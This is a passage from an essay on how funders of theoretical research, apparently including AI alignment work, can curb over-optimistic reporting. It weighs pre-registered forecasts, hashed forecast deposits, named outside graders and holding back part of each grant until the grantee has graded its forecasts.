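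With these invented numbers, no remedy works alone. An outside grader comes closest, but helps little when a forecast is too vague to grade.

Registration has the best evidence from other fields. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large heart disease trials funded by one US institute. Starting in 2000, researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before then, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published afterwards. Other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Some psychology journals go further and accept a paper based on its plan, before anyone knows the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of these papers confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary ones. Part of this gap may come from researchers choosing riskier questions when they know the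 journal will publish either answer, which would be good in a theoretical field.

A theorist can register what she expects to have tested or proved by a given date and what she would count as failure, even if she can't register a theorem she hasn't thought of yet. For private work, she could deposit the forecast with someone she trusts, or publish a cryptographic hash of the text, which would later prove that she hadn't altered it. Either would take almost no effort. The hash would be useful only if she revealed the text, so she would also need to promise a date for doing so.

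Outside graders are harder to find, because few people can follow the mathematics and many of those who can are colleagues or rivals. Baig, Joren and Benton also found that experts disagree widely about which research is promising. A grader should therefore answer a narrower question, such as whether a method ran on a trained network by the agreed date. The funder should name the grader before the work begins, so that the theorist knows from the start that she will have to explain herself, which is one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A grader who kept quiet about their own opinion of the agenda would satisfy another.

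Paying for negative results is the easiest remedy to get wrong, because a bonus for failure would reward people who tried less hard. It would be better to pay the same amount for a full account whether or not the forecasts came true. A funder could hold back the last tenth of each grant until the grantee had graded every forecast in the application. Holding back a tenth of Timaeus's Manifund money, about $8,000, would have given it a financial reason to send its final report on time.
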